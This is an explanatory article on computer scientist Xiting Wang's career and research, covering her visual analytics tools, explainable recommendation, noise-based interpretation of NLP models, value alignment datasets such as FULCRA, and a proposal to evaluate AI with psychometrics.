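# Xiting Wang's career and research, from visual analytics to language model alignment

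## Education, posts and main collaborators

Xiting Wang is a computer scientist at Renmin University of China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. She studied at Tsinghua University and spent about six years at Microsoft Research Asia, also in Beijing. She now works mostly on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to write or continue text on request.

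Her first field was visual analytics, which combines automatic data analysis with interactive graphics so that a person can explore and correct the results. At Microsoft she moved into explainable AI, the study of how to show people why a model gave a particular output. She first published on alignment, the problem of making an AI system act according to human intentions or values, in 2023.

Wang worked for ten years on tools for inspecting what an algorithm had done before she began studying what an LLM ought to do, and she has kept her earlier interest in inspection. Several of her recent papers are about finding concepts such as harm or benevolence in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for a given input. Others are about the reward model, which developers train to score outputs as people would and then use to train another model.

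### Degrees and posts

The most complete dated outline of Wang's career is a copy of her CV on an aggregator site. It lists a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering from 2007 to 2011 and a doctorate in computer science from 2011 to 2017, both at Tsinghua. She then worked at Microsoft Research Asia until 2023, rising from researcher to senior researcher and then principal researcher. She joined Renmin as an assistant professor in 2023 and became an associate professor in 2024.

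An aggregator's copy of a CV is weak evidence on its own, but it can be checked against two of the short author biographies that journals of the IEEE, the engineering society, print at the end of articles. *Online Visual Analytics of Text Streams* (2015), by Liu, Yin, Wang and colleagues, lists Wang as a PhD candidate in Tsinghua's Institute for Advanced Study who already holds a Tsinghua degree in electronics engineering. *Interactive Steering of Hierarchical Clustering* (2020), by Yang, Wang, Lu and colleagues, lists her as a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Asia with a Tsinghua doctorate in computer science. Both biographies agree with the CV, and they agree with each other if Wang was based at the institute while studying for a doctorate in computer science. Neither names her doctoral supervisor. Shixia Liu, a visualization researcher at Tsinghua, is the obvious guess because she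 co-wrote everything Wang published as a student, but co-authorship does not establish supervision.

Wang was still a senior researcher in July 2022. If the CV is correct that she became a principal researcher, she was promoted in her last year or so at Microsoft.

Printed affiliations date Wang's move to Renmin only roughly. She was first author of a paper proposing to evaluate AI with psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological properties. The preprint version of December 2023 still lists her affiliation as Microsoft, and the journal version of 2026 lists Renmin, so she had moved by then. The preprint is consistent with a departure from Microsoft in early 2024, but also with one in mid-2023, because researchers often keep the affiliation under which they did the work, and revised preprints tend to keep their old title pages.

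Conference websites also lag. The IEEE VIS *conference committee* page for 2023 lists Wang under Microsoft, and its *Full Papers Program Committee* page for 2024 still lists her at Microsoft Research Asia, a year after she left according to the CV. In March 2024, Wang posted a paper on mathematical reasoning in LLMs with eight co-authors, including Ji-Rong Wen, executive dean of the Gaoling School according to *Our Vision*, the school's home page. Co-authorship is only weak evidence that she had joined the school, but it is consistent with a move in 2023, which remains the best available date, though the month is unknown.

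### Conference roles and a keynote

IEEE VIS is the main annual conference on visualization. Wang was one of its three archive chairs in 2023, and in 2024 she served on the committee that reviews its full papers. Several of her earlier co-authors also held posts at the 2023 conference. Wenwen Dou chaired papers in one of its six areas, Mengchen Liu chaired tutorials, and Mennatallah El-Assady helped to run the application spotlights. Wang's appointments suggest that she remained active among visualization researchers even after years of working mainly on recommender systems and text generation. She also reports that AAAI, a large general AI conference, named her best senior programme committee member in 2021.

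The clearest account of Wang's thinking late in her Microsoft years comes from her opening keynote on 15 July 2022 at a workshop on how to judge the explanations that recommender systems give users. The workshop was held alongside SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval. According to *Report on the 1st Workshop on Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Piscopo, Inel and colleagues, 2022), she said that explanations can raise clicks by as much as 40%, yet practitioners usually prefer to build a new recommender for a much smaller gain in accuracy. The report gives no citation for the 40% figure, so it is best read as the upper end of what she had seen or heard of as an industrial researcher.

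Wang's advice on evaluation depended on how the explanation is produced. In a self-explainable recommender, the reasoning that produces the recommendation is itself readable. Such a model may be less accurate, so Wang advised checking accuracy first. A post-hoc method leaves an opaque recommender unchanged and explains its output afterwards. For these methods, the priority is fidelity, or how well the explanation reflects the way the recommender really works.

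Readability and usefulness then need tests of their own, and Wang went through four, from the cheapest to the most demanding:

- A case study prints a few real explanations for readers to look at. Wang urged everyone in the field to do at least this much.
- An automatic experiment scores explanations by formula, for instance by their overlap with reviews that users wrote. It costs little, but good datasets and good formulas are hard to find.
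- A user study can test any goal with real people, even in small numbers, at a price in time and money.
- An online experiment puts the model into a live product and counts what users do.

She closed by arguing that the field needed common criteria more than further tuning of existing methods, and that it should build benchmarks with help from psychology and cognitive science. Fifteen months later, she and her co-authors, including psychologists, posted the psychometrics paper, which extended the same criticism of measurement to AI systems in general.

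### Namesakes in the publication record

Most information about Wang's collaborators comes from publication lists, which need to be cleared of duplicates first. In April 2025, Wang's page on dblp, the standard computer science bibliography, listed 105 records: 18 journal articles, 51 conference papers and 36 preprints and similar items. Many of the preprints are early versions of papers also listed under a conference or journal, so the total counts many papers twice.

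Other people called Xiting Wang make the errors worse. Seven of the records are almost certainly theirs:

- a simulation of drug resistance in lung cancer (2016)
- a method for predicting how the body handles a drug (2020)
- a method for classifying drugs (2021)
- a search for alloy catalysts (2022)
- a forecast of the remaining life of aero-engines (2022)
- a tool for recognising biological database identifiers (2023)
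- a study of dust and haze over Lanzhou (2024)

None of the seven shares a co-author with the rest of the list. Six are journal articles, so a third of the journal articles on the page are by somebody else. The two drug papers from 2020 and 2021 have "Xiting Wang" as first author, so a count of first authorships would also be wrong.

Automatic profiles reproduce this confusion. The Rankless profile *Xiting Wang*, which draws on the open index OpenAlex, credits her with 43 papers and 885 citations, and places 13 of the papers in molecular biology and 14 in artificial intelligence. Yet the co-authors it names, including Xing Xie and Shixia Liu, are the computer scientist's. The profile therefore seems to include other people's papers and omit many of hers, so neither total is a reliable measure of her output.

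An ORCID, a permanent number that a researcher keeps through changes of job, helps to tell these people apart. The computer scientist's is 0000-0001-5768-1095, and a paper with that number attached is hers. Authors and publishers often leave the number out, so a paper without it may still be hers, and readers then have to judge by its subject and co-authors.

### Collaborators by period

The dblp list up to April 2025 contains 62 publications, excluding preprints and the seven stray papers. They fall into three periods, which match the three employers or universities in the CV fairly well.

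| Period | Papers | With Shixia Liu | With Baining Guo | With Xing Xie | Wang first author | Wang last author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2018–2023 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024–April 2025 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Liu co-authored all ten papers Wang published as a student, and Baining Guo co-authored six of them. Liu had been a lead researcher at Microsoft Research Asia before joining Tsinghua, and Guo was a senior computer graphics researcher at the same laboratory. So Wang had working ties to Microsoft from her first publication in 2013, four years before she took a job there. Her student papers are about following topics through large bodies of text, and the best known is TopicPanorama, a system for comparing topics across several sources. Wang and Liu kept working together after the doctorate, publishing six more articles between 2018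 and 2022, all in the same IEEE visualization journal.

Wang's main collaborator at Microsoft was Xing Xie, who led the laboratory's Social Computing group, where she worked. The group applied machine learning to people's online activity, such as reading news, reviewing products and sharing stories. This gave Wang practical problems in which users wanted explanations, and explainable recommendation became her main subject. Her papers with Xie also cover fake news, clickbait, personalised headlines, advertising text and fairness in news recommendation. She is second author of half of the 40 papers from 2018 to 2023, usually after a more junior researcher. Jingyue Gao, for example, is first author of five of them, on subjects from recommendation to medical diagnosis.

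Wang moved into alignment through the same group. Xiaoyuan Yi began co-authoring papers with her in 2022, at first on clickbait and conversational recommendation. Jing Yao joined the laboratory in July of that year, according to Microsoft Research's *Jing Yao*, with two degrees from Renmin and a background in recommendation and search. Between August and November 2023, Yao, Yi, Wang and Xie, with others, posted three preprints on which human values an AI system should follow. All four had previously worked on recommendation or text generation. They began the alignment work before the earliest datable paper that lists Wang at Renmin, where she continued it.

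Wang's place in the order of authors changed at Renmin. In computer science, the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work. Wang is not last author on any of the fifty papers up to 2023. In 2024 she is last author on two, one about safety risks in LLMs, led by Zhihao Xu, and one about how to evaluate explanations, led by Meng Li. By 2026 this had become her normal position. Her author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists nine papers from that year, and she is last author on six.

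Xu and Li stand out among the first authors in this period. Xu led three of the nine papers of 2026, on conflicts between training goals, on teaching models to use tools, and on getting a reasoning model to identify the most important human preference before it answers. Li has worked on training models from human preferences and, more recently, on agents that learn from how their environment responds to them. Wang and Ruihua Song share an interest in text generation: persuasive dialogue, answers for online shoppers, the related-work sections of academic papers, and creative writing. They had already co-authored a 2019 paper with Xie on giving chatbot replies a fitting emotion.

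Wang kept working with her former colleagues after she left. The April 2024 preprint of Xu's paper on safety risks lists Yao and Xie among its authors, although dblp's entry for the conference version lists neither. That same year, Yao, Yi, Yifan Gong, Wang and Xie published a paper introducing a dataset for mapping LLM outputs to basic human values. The five wrote another paper in 2026, with one other author, on a method for choosing which training examples to keep when a model learns from human feedback.

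## Visual tools and explainable models, 2013 to 2023

Wang's first paper, at the data-mining conference KDD in 2013, was about sorting a stream of documents into a tree of topics, with broad topics near the root and narrower ones on the branches. Many clustering methods build such trees by merging two groups at a time, which splits a subject with five natural parts into a series of artificial pairs. Wang and her co-authors instead let each topic have any number of subtopics and updated the trees as new documents arrived.

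Two papers from 2016 were about how ideas pass from one social group to another. Wang led the one for a visual analytics conference, and Yangxin Zhong led the one for AAAI. Like this pair of papers, her student projects often combined an algorithm that finds a structure in text with a visualization that lets someone judge that structure.

### TopicPanorama

Wang was second author of the 2014 conference paper on TopicPanorama and first author of the longer journal version in 2016. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) briefly describes how TopicPanorama works.

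The system first builds a topic graph for each source. Each node is a topic, and links join topics that tend to occur together. A matching algorithm then looks for nodes in different graphs that represent the same topic and merges the graphs into one. Each source has its own colour, and a topic that several sources share appears as a small pie chart.

This matching goes wrong fairly often because different topics can use the same words. TopicPanorama therefore estimates how uncertain each match is and can display the estimate as a mark on the node. A user who finds a bad match can undo it. The system then uses the correction to update its measure of which features make two topics similar, and runs the matching again.

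In the published example, a public relations manager studying topics related to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo was interested in games. She switched on the uncertainty marks and found two matches that paired Microsoft's Xbox games with Yahoo's sport games. She undid one of them. When the system matched the graphs again, it repaired the other, and both now correctly linked Google's sport games to Yahoo's.

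This result is attractive because an algorithm helps little if a person has to fix every error by hand. But a user's mistaken correction can spread too, and one example isn't enough to show how often either happens.

### The 2017 survey

The paper that contains this example is a survey, which Wang wrote with Shixia Liu, Mengchen Liu and Jun Zhu in the last year of her doctorate. Its subject is machine learning models in general, and it marks her turn from text collections to the models themselves. Liu and colleagues complained that most people treated a model as a black box and improved it by slow trial and error. They sorted the visual tools that might help into three groups, according to the user's task:

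- Understanding means finding out how a model works. CNNVis, for example, groups similar neurons so that an expert can look over an image-recognition network with thousands of neurons and millions of connections.
- Diagnosis means finding out why training gave a poor result. A tool called Squares draws each example as a box, solid if the model classified it correctly and striped if not.
- Refinement means putting the user's knowledge back into the model. TopicPanorama belongs here.

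All these tools explain a model from the outside. The survey also called for models with explanations built into their own workings. It cited a program that assembles concepts from simple parts and had outperformed deep learning at recognising a new category from a single example. But it acknowledged that deep networks, though less explainable, still performed better on tasks with plenty of training data, such as speech recognition.

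Over the next six years, Wang wrote some papers on measuring what goes on inside opaque networks and others on building networks whose reasoning people can read.

### How much noise a word can take

A common way to explain a language model is to score each input word by how much it affects the model. Many methods compute the score from gradients, which measure how fast a number inside the network changes when the input changes slightly. In *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (2019), Guan, Wang and colleagues pointed out that such scores are hard to compare. In one example, gradients made the third layer of a network look the most important only because its parameters were large. Chaoyu Guan, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang contributed equally to the paper.

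Their alternative is to ask how much noise a word can take before a layer's activation changes. The network represents each word as an embedding, a list of K numbers. The method adds random noise to every embedding in a sentence and looks for the noise levels that minimise this quantity:

L = Σᵢ (−log σᵢ) + (1 / Kλ) · E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / σ_S²

Here σᵢ is the size of the noise on word i, s is the layer's original activation, Φ(x̃) is its activation for the noisy sentence, and E is the average over many draws of the noise. Dividing by σ_S², the usual variance of the activation, puts different layers on a common scale. The first term falls as the noise grows, while the second rises as the activation moves away from s. The constant λ sets the balance between them. In the sentence "It is very funny!", a layer of a network that classifies sentiment might tolerate a lot of noise on "it" but very little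 on "funny".

Each noise level then gives an entropy, which measures how uncertain someone would remain about the word if they knew only the activation:

H = (K/2) log(2πe) + K log σ

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, so K = 2, and the method finds σ = 2 for "it" and σ = 0.5 for "funny". With natural logarithms, the first term is 2.84 for both words. The second is 2 × log 2 = 1.39 for "it" and 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39 for "funny", so the entropies are 4.22 and 1.45. The higher entropy for "it" means that many different inputs could replace it and produce nearly the same activation. The layer has therefore discarded most of the information about "it" but kept much more about "funny".

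For simplicity, the calculation treats words as independent of one another, even though they clearly aren't in a phrase such as "not good". It also assumes bell-shaped noise of equal size in every direction, and a noisy embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real word.

The most convincing test used a task whose solution is partly known in advance. Guan and colleagues trained a small network to reverse strings of the letters a, b, c and d, which it did with 81% accuracy. To produce the next letter, such a network needs information about which letters it has just handled and where they stood in the original string. The noise measure showed this pattern very clearly, gradients and an older noise-based method showed it less clearly, and layer-wise relevance propagation did not show it.

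Guan and colleagues then compared four networks on real text. BERT, which had already learned from a large body of general text, judged the sentiment of film reviews with 93% accuracy, compared with 82% to 85% for the other three. According to the measure, BERT dropped words like "to" and "it" in its early layers and kept words like "charm" and "memorable", while the others often kept "and" and "the". The researchers concluded that BERT performs well because it discards meaningless words early. That is a reasonable guess, but BERT also differs from the other networks in size, design and prior training, and nobody tested whether preventing it from discarding those words would change its accuracy.

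The measure was also useful for tuning networks. One experiment varied a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. Under the heaviest penalty, the last layer retained only the word "rare" from a review that praised a film as a rare bird with charm. When the penalty was halved, the layer also retained "charm". A developer who saw this would know to relax the penalty, but could not have learned that from the gradient scores.

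### DeepNLPVis and its expert users

Wang and her former colleagues at Tsinghua later built a visual tool, DeepNLPVis, based on the measure. For *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) first asked developers what they needed. Of the 38 who completed the questionnaire, 79% said existing tools made it hard to find problems in training data, such as wrong labels.

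The noise measure shows how much a word matters to a prediction. DeepNLPVis adds the direction of the word's effect by checking whether the model's score for a class rises or falls when noise hides the word. In one case, a model misclassified a business story about Google's stock market flotation as science and technology, and the tool showed "google" pushing it towards that class from the earliest layers. The tool also tracks how words affect each other, which partly corrects for the assumption of independence. For example, it can show "good" turning negative at the sixth layer as it takes in information from "n't".

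Two experts tried the tool on their own questions. One compared BERT with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. The LSTM classified 98.28% of its training sentences correctly but only 88.53% of new ones. Its most important positive word was "deceptively", because the word appeared in 35 positive training examples and one negative. The network had learned a shortcut, a link between a word and a label that holds in the training data but has little to do with the word's meaning.

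The expert then trained the LSTM to imitate BERT's outputs, a technique called distillation, and accuracy rose from 88.53% to 89.33%. Li and colleagues call these figures test accuracy, but they match 772 and 779 correct answers out of the 872 sentences in the validation set, and no whole number of the 1,821 test sentences gives either percentage. The LSTM therefore classified seven more sentences correctly, a gain that could easily be chance. Distillation also does not target any particular word, so the rise cannot be credited to fixing "deceptively".

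The other expert repaired the data directly. He found that BERT treated "dvd" as a negative word because it appeared in 39 negative training examples and 14 positive ones. He deleted "dvd" and one other misleading word, and corrected two contradictory labels. After retraining, the model got right eight sentences it had previously got wrong. But he had chosen the repairs by studying the model's mistakes, so success on those sentences is little evidence of how it would perform on new text.

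Five experts, including these two, then gave interviews of about an hour each. All five found the pictures informative and thought the tool was worth the time it took to learn, about 25 minutes on average. They worried that the display would become unreadable for larger models and longer texts, and they wanted the tool to correct a model semi-automatically once they had found a fault.

Case studies like these can show that a skilled person can use a tool to find a real problem. Anyone can confirm the imbalance for "deceptively" by counting its 35 positive examples. But the case studies cannot show that the tool finds such problems more often or faster than a simpler method. The study had no comparison group, and a script that lists words with lopsided labels might have caught "deceptively" too. The five experts had also helped set the requirements for DeepNLPVis, so they were likely to find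 that it suited them.

Wang has continued to work on visualization since moving to Renmin. A 2026 paper is about circle packing, a way of arranging circles compactly without overlap that designers use to draw groups and hierarchies.

### Explaining recommendations

At Microsoft, most of Wang's work on explanation was for people with no interest in models, such as shoppers and readers who wanted to know why a system had recommended something. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Explainable Recommendation* (2018), Wang, Chen and colleagues criticised existing methods that either ignored how the recommender worked or worked with only one kind of recommender. Neither kind of method could easily guarantee that the explanations read well, for example that they were consistent.

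Their framework uses reinforcement learning to train an explanation generator that is separate from the recommender, which stays unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards outputs with higher rewards. This suits the problem because the reward can depend on what a recommender does without requiring access to its internals. Designers can also adjust the reward to favour different qualities in different applications.

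The generator in the paper is a neural network that builds an explanation out of whole sentences. It gives a probability to every possible selection of sentences, based on how much attention a particular user is likely to pay to each. A recurrent component makes each choice depend on the earlier ones, which should help it avoid picking two sentences that make the same point. The sentences probably come from customer reviews, because *EXTRA*, a later paper that offers datasets for ranking explanations, cites 2018 work by Wang and others as an example of that approach.

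In offline experiments, the method explained both collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, and recommenders based on deep learning. Human judges found its explanations significantly more useful than those from competing methods.

A useful explanation may still not reflect the system's actual reason, however. Suppose a system recommends a phone because people with similar histories bought it, but explains the choice with a review sentence about the battery. The sentence may be accurate and help the shopper decide, yet have nothing to do with why the system chose the phone. Human raters cannot detect this because they do not know the reason either. Wang and colleagues did at least make the recommender's behaviour part of the problem, which many earlier methods had not done, but a generator can still learn to predict what a recommender will do from clues the recommender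 never used. Wang's advice in her 2022 keynote to check the fidelity of post-hoc explanations first addresses this weakness.

Another response is to make the explanation part of the recommender, as urged in the 2017 survey. In *Explainable Recommendation Through Attentive Multi-View Learning* (2019), Gao, Wang and colleagues tried to ease the trade-off between explainability and accuracy with a deep network whose initial structure was explainable.

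Wang also worked on recommenders that reason over a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links things such as films, actors and directors. A system might start from a film the user liked, follow a link to its director, and arrive at another film by the same person. If the system actually finds its recommendations by following such links, the path accurately records how it reached them. The path is still only a partial explanation, because a neural network usually selects which link to follow, and the path does not show why it selected the director over the lead actor.

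Two of the papers listed on dblp use reinforcement learning to train such systems. The 2020 paper, by Kangzhi Zhao, Wang and others, adds demonstrations, which are examples of good behaviour for the program to learn from. Wang was first author of *Multi-level Recommendation Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which extends the reasoning to several levels. She was also second author of a 2022 paper on deep models that explain their own output through logical rules, and of a 2023 paper that used ideas from causality to interpret models. The causal approach is directly relevant to the phone example, where the question is whether the battery affected the recommendation.

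Wang used reinforcement learning for persuasion as well as explanation. In 2021 she was first author of a paper on training language models to write attractive text ads. Testing such ads on live users is more informative than any offline score, because advertisers want to know whether people click.

The claim that Microsoft used some of this work in Bing and Microsoft News is plausible. Search engines sell text advertisements, and Wang's papers on news recommendation and personalised headlines would suit a news service. But the claim needs separate evidence for each paper, because a suitable subject does not prove that a product used the method. The abstract for the 2018 framework mentions only offline experiments and human judges.

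## Defining human values for AI and measuring AI with psychometrics

Most of the models in Wang's earlier papers did one job, such as classifying reviews or recommending phones, so it was fairly clear what good performance meant. A general-purpose LLM can attempt almost anything, which raises the questions of what developers should align it with and how they can measure its abilities. Wang and her colleagues at Microsoft took up both questions in 2023.

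### Instructions, preferences and values

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi et al., 2023), on which Wang is third of five authors, sorted existing alignment research by its goal. The most basic goal is that a model should carry out instructions, which developers usually teach with examples of tasks and correct outputs. But a model can complete a task and still be rude, unreadable or far too brief, so many developers also train it to satisfy people's preferences, using a reward model trained on people's choices between outputs. These choices contain biases and contradictions and don't show why people preferred one output, so the resulting model may treat similar questions differently. Yao and colleagues therefore favoured human values as the goal, meaning explicit principles about what is good and what ought to be done. The best-known principle was that a model should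 be helpful, honest and harmless. Writing values down makes the goal clearer but requires someone to choose them.

### Value FULCRA and BaseAlign

Three months later, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, proposed taking the values from social science. AI researchers had mostly worked from lists of risks, such as insults or breaches of privacy, and a list of that kind does not cover a risk that nobody has thought of yet. The group turned to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory describes ten basic human values. People in all cultures recognise these broad motives but give them different importance. Nine of the ten fall neatly into four groups:

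- openness to change: self-direction and stimulation
- self-enhancement: achievement and power
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition
- self-transcendence: benevolence, which is concern for people close to oneself, and universalism, which is concern for everyone and for nature

The tenth, hedonism, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

FULCRA is a dataset that pairs LLM outputs with value vectors, each a list of ten scores. A score of +1 means the output supports a value, −1 means it opposes the value, and 0 means there is no clear connection. The first version used two LLM answers to each of 2,500 questions, most of which testers had written to provoke harmful answers.

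GPT-4 did most of the annotation. It labelled each answer five times, using different prompts, on 58 specific items that make up the ten values. One prompt told it to go through the items one by one, for example, and another changed their order. A majority vote settled each label unless the five labels differed too much, in which case three people with master's degrees in psychology decided. The 2024 conference version, on which Wang is fourth of five authors, enlarged the dataset from 5,000 pairs to 20,000.

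Yao and colleagues checked the labels on 200 answers. GPT-4's runs with different prompts agreed with one another about as well as the human annotators did, at around 0.72 for the ten values. The annotators agreed much more closely when they revised GPT-4's labels instead of labeling from scratch. The group took this as a sign that the labels were sound, but people tend to stay close to a plausible answer they have already seen, so some of the extra agreement may have come from seeing GPT-4's labels.

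BaseAlign, the alignment method in the 2024 version, also represents the developer's goal as a value vector. An evaluator model trained on FULCRA scores each new answer, and training favours answers whose vectors lie close to the target. In reinforcement learning, the reward can be the negative of this distance.

One question in FULCRA is how much hitmen cost. Suppose a developer sets a target of +1 for achievement, conformity, security and benevolence, and 0 for the other six values. The target and the curt refusal in this table are invented, but the scores for the other two answers come from the dataset. Distance is measured in a straight line.

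| Answer | Achievement | Conformity | Security | Benevolence | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that it is illegal and offers help | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Refuses curtly (invented) | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Lists prices | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 |

For the list of prices, the differences from the target are 0, 2, 2 and 1, so the distance is √(0 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Both refusals would get the same safe-or-unsafe label, but the more considerate one is closer to the target. The developer could take a different target from a panel of experts, a national survey of values, or an individual user's questionnaire answers.

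The quality of the signal depends on the accuracy of the evaluator. The best evaluator in the 2023 experiments, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, gave the right score 83.2% of the time on average across the ten values. Its accuracy was 94.4% on stimulation but only 71.6% on security and 63.0% on benevolence. Stimulation seldom came up in the data, so an evaluator could do well on it by nearly always answering "no connection". Security and benevolence, the values that matter most when someone asks about hitmen, came up often.

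The evaluator did rank whole models sensibly. On 500 provocative questions, it gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 higher scores than Vicuna-13B on the values most closely related to safety, and a separate reward model and a safety check by ChatGPT put the models in the same order. According to the abstract of the 2024 version in the ACL Anthology, BaseAlign aligned models better than existing methods with less data.

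There is less evidence that basic values can reveal new risks. The 2023 version gives one example, workplace manipulation, which existing safety benchmarks did not list but which still received a recognisable value vector. This shows that the scheme can describe a new risk once someone has noticed it, but not that the scheme would have led anyone to notice it.

All these models are now long out of date, but researchers still debate which values to use. In 2025 Wang and others used the same ten values in ConVA, a method that changes a model's activations directly. That year another group built a value system specifically for LLMs, and it predicted their safety better than Schwartz's did. Schwartz derived his values from studies of people, and the same ten dimensions may not be the best way to describe a machine. Wang was already making a version of this argument in her work on measurement.

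### From a workshop to a paper

On 11 April 2023 Wang hosted the opening and first session of Microsoft Research's *Workshop on Understanding and Evaluating Big Models for Human Intelligence and Learning*, an online meeting of AI researchers and psychologists. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia, gave the keynote in her session. He described more than two decades of attempts to bring psychology into AI evaluation and argued that average scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, were no longer adequate. Wang then chaired a panel on what each field could learn from the other.

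The paper that followed, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, has seven authors, six of whom took part in the workshop. Fang Luo, a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, opened the workshop with Wang. David Stillwell, of the University of Cambridge, sat on her panel, and his colleague Luning Sun hosted the second session. Xing Xie closed the day. The acknowledgements list all eight other speakers and panellists.

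Luo and Xie started the project and supervised it with Sun. Wang and Liming Jiang, the only author not on the programme, wrote the early drafts. Wang's place as first author therefore reflects her work developing and writing the argument, though Hernández-Orallo and others had been making much of it for years. Xie discussed the paper that December on Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2023). He recalled the workshop taking place in February, but the programme gives the April date.

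### Why measure constructs

In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), Wang, Jiang and colleagues argued that evaluators should test fewer separate tasks and more constructs. A construct is a property that people can't observe directly but infer from behaviour on many tasks. Spatial reasoning, for example, helps with finding a route, recognising a rotated shape and drawing plans for an engine.

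They gave three reasons. The first is prediction. Developers can't test a medical assistant on every case it will meet, but they can estimate how it will handle a new one if they know how well it reasons about symptoms and communicates with patients. The second is explanation, because a low score on a construct suggests why a system fails at several apparently unrelated tasks. As an example, they cited an analysis of 29 LLMs on 27 cognitive tasks, in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for much of the variation in performance. The third is quality control. AI researchers often publish a benchmark without checking whether it is a good test, and psychologists have spent a century working out how to check this.

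Wang and colleagues also warned against giving LLMs tests written for people, as several researchers had done with personality questionnaires. Reversing the order of the questions has little effect on people's answers but can substantially change an LLM's. Even a test that gives consistent results may rest on an assumption that holds only for people. For instance, quick thinking is associated with high ability in humans, but a small model usually runs faster than a large one without being more capable.

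### Finding, measuring and validating a construct

The paper sets out three stages for building a proper test. The first is to identify a construct. Experts can propose one from theory and observation, or researchers can look for one in data using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few variables underlying many correlated scores. Constructs borrowed from psychology may need new definitions. For example, a definition of emotional intelligence for AI might keep the ability to recognise other people's feelings but drop awareness of one's own.

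Testers then write items that depend on the construct and as little as possible on anything else. To score the answers, Wang and colleagues recommended item response theory, which models the chance that a particular test-taker gets a particular item right. Its common two-parameter formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a system has θ = 1 and the items have a = 1.5, its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82 on an item of difficulty 0 and 1 / (1 + e^(1.5)) = 0.18 on an item of difficulty 2. If a were 0.5, the chances would be 0.62 and 0.38, and the items would separate strong systems from weak ones less well.

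The same system would therefore score about 82% on a test made of the easier items and 18% on one made of the harder items. Most benchmarks would report those percentages without adjusting for difficulty. Item response theory does adjust, so it would estimate an ability of about 1 from either test. This helps AI testers, who have to keep replacing items that have leaked into training data but still want to compare new systems with old ones. They can also choose each item to suit the system being tested, which saves time.

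The last stage is to check the test's reliability and validity. A reliable test gives consistent results: the same system gets similar scores when it takes the test twice, and the items broadly agree with one another. Validity is how well the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores on a valid test of critical thinking should correlate much more with scores for argumentation than with scores for spatial reasoning. They should also predict outcomes outside the test, such as user satisfaction. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a badly designed maths test might consistently measure reading ability. Similarly, the agreement between GPT-4's runs on FULCRA is evidence only of reliability.

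### Unstable answers and the missing population

The formula works only if each item's difficulty is already known. For human tests, psychologists usually measure difficulty by giving the items to a large sample from a defined population, such as all 15-year-olds in a country. LLMs have no such population, because new models replace old ones every few months and many share training data or descend from the same base model. Xie called this a notable challenge in the podcast.

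It isn't clear what counts as one test-taker. A model told to act as a lawyer and then a child may perform like two different people, and a model may or may not be the same "person" after further training. Wang and colleagues suggested looking at how much the answers vary. Testers could treat a model's answers under different settings as repeated measurements of one individual if they vary as little as one person's do from day to day, or as a population if they vary as much as answers from different people. However, testers can make a model's answers more or less varied by changing how randomly it picks words, so the result would depend partly on their choice.

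The finding about reordered questions is a good reason not to trust human questionnaires when testing AI, but it is also a problem for the paper's own proposal, because a test written specially for AI consists of prompts too. Testers can average over many versions if the effect of wording is random, but averaging will not remove the error if a certain wording consistently raises the score. In that case, the test may be measuring a second construct by accident. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew which prompts had which effect, and they left open whether to fix the test or the system when results are unstable.

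Some later work suggests that the questionnaire format is part of the problem. Most personality tests allow a model to agree with every flattering statement. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a preprint in which six frontier models instead had to divide a fixed budget among 12 kinds of behaviour, so that more of one meant less of another. Each model showed a stable profile of its own.

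### Evidence since 2023

The 2023 preprint was a proposal and contained no experiments. Its boldest claim was that evaluators could confidently predict how a system would perform as a medical assistant without testing it on specific medical tasks. Wang was later fourth author of a journal article about that example, *Beyond Benchmarks*, with Sun, Gibbons and colleagues. *Beyond Benchmarks* suggested constructs and forms of assessment for the skills, knowledge and behaviour that safe medical practice requires. Like the preprint, it proposed a method, and it kept a role for human oversight.

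Wang also co-authored a study of creativity that Luning Sun led and posted in December 2024. It compared LLMs with people on 13 tasks. The best models, Claude and GPT-4, scored at the 52nd percentile, about level with the average person. They were better at solving problems and producing varied ideas than at creative writing. Ten answers from one model were together about as creative as the answers of eight to ten people.

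That last comparison treats repeated answers from one model as answers from a group, which raises the population problem. Ten answers may differ enough to resemble ten people's, but thousands of users asking the same model could still end up with similar ideas. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that stories written with ChatGPT's help were more alike than stories people wrote alone. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, also disagree with the more optimistic view of what models can do collectively.

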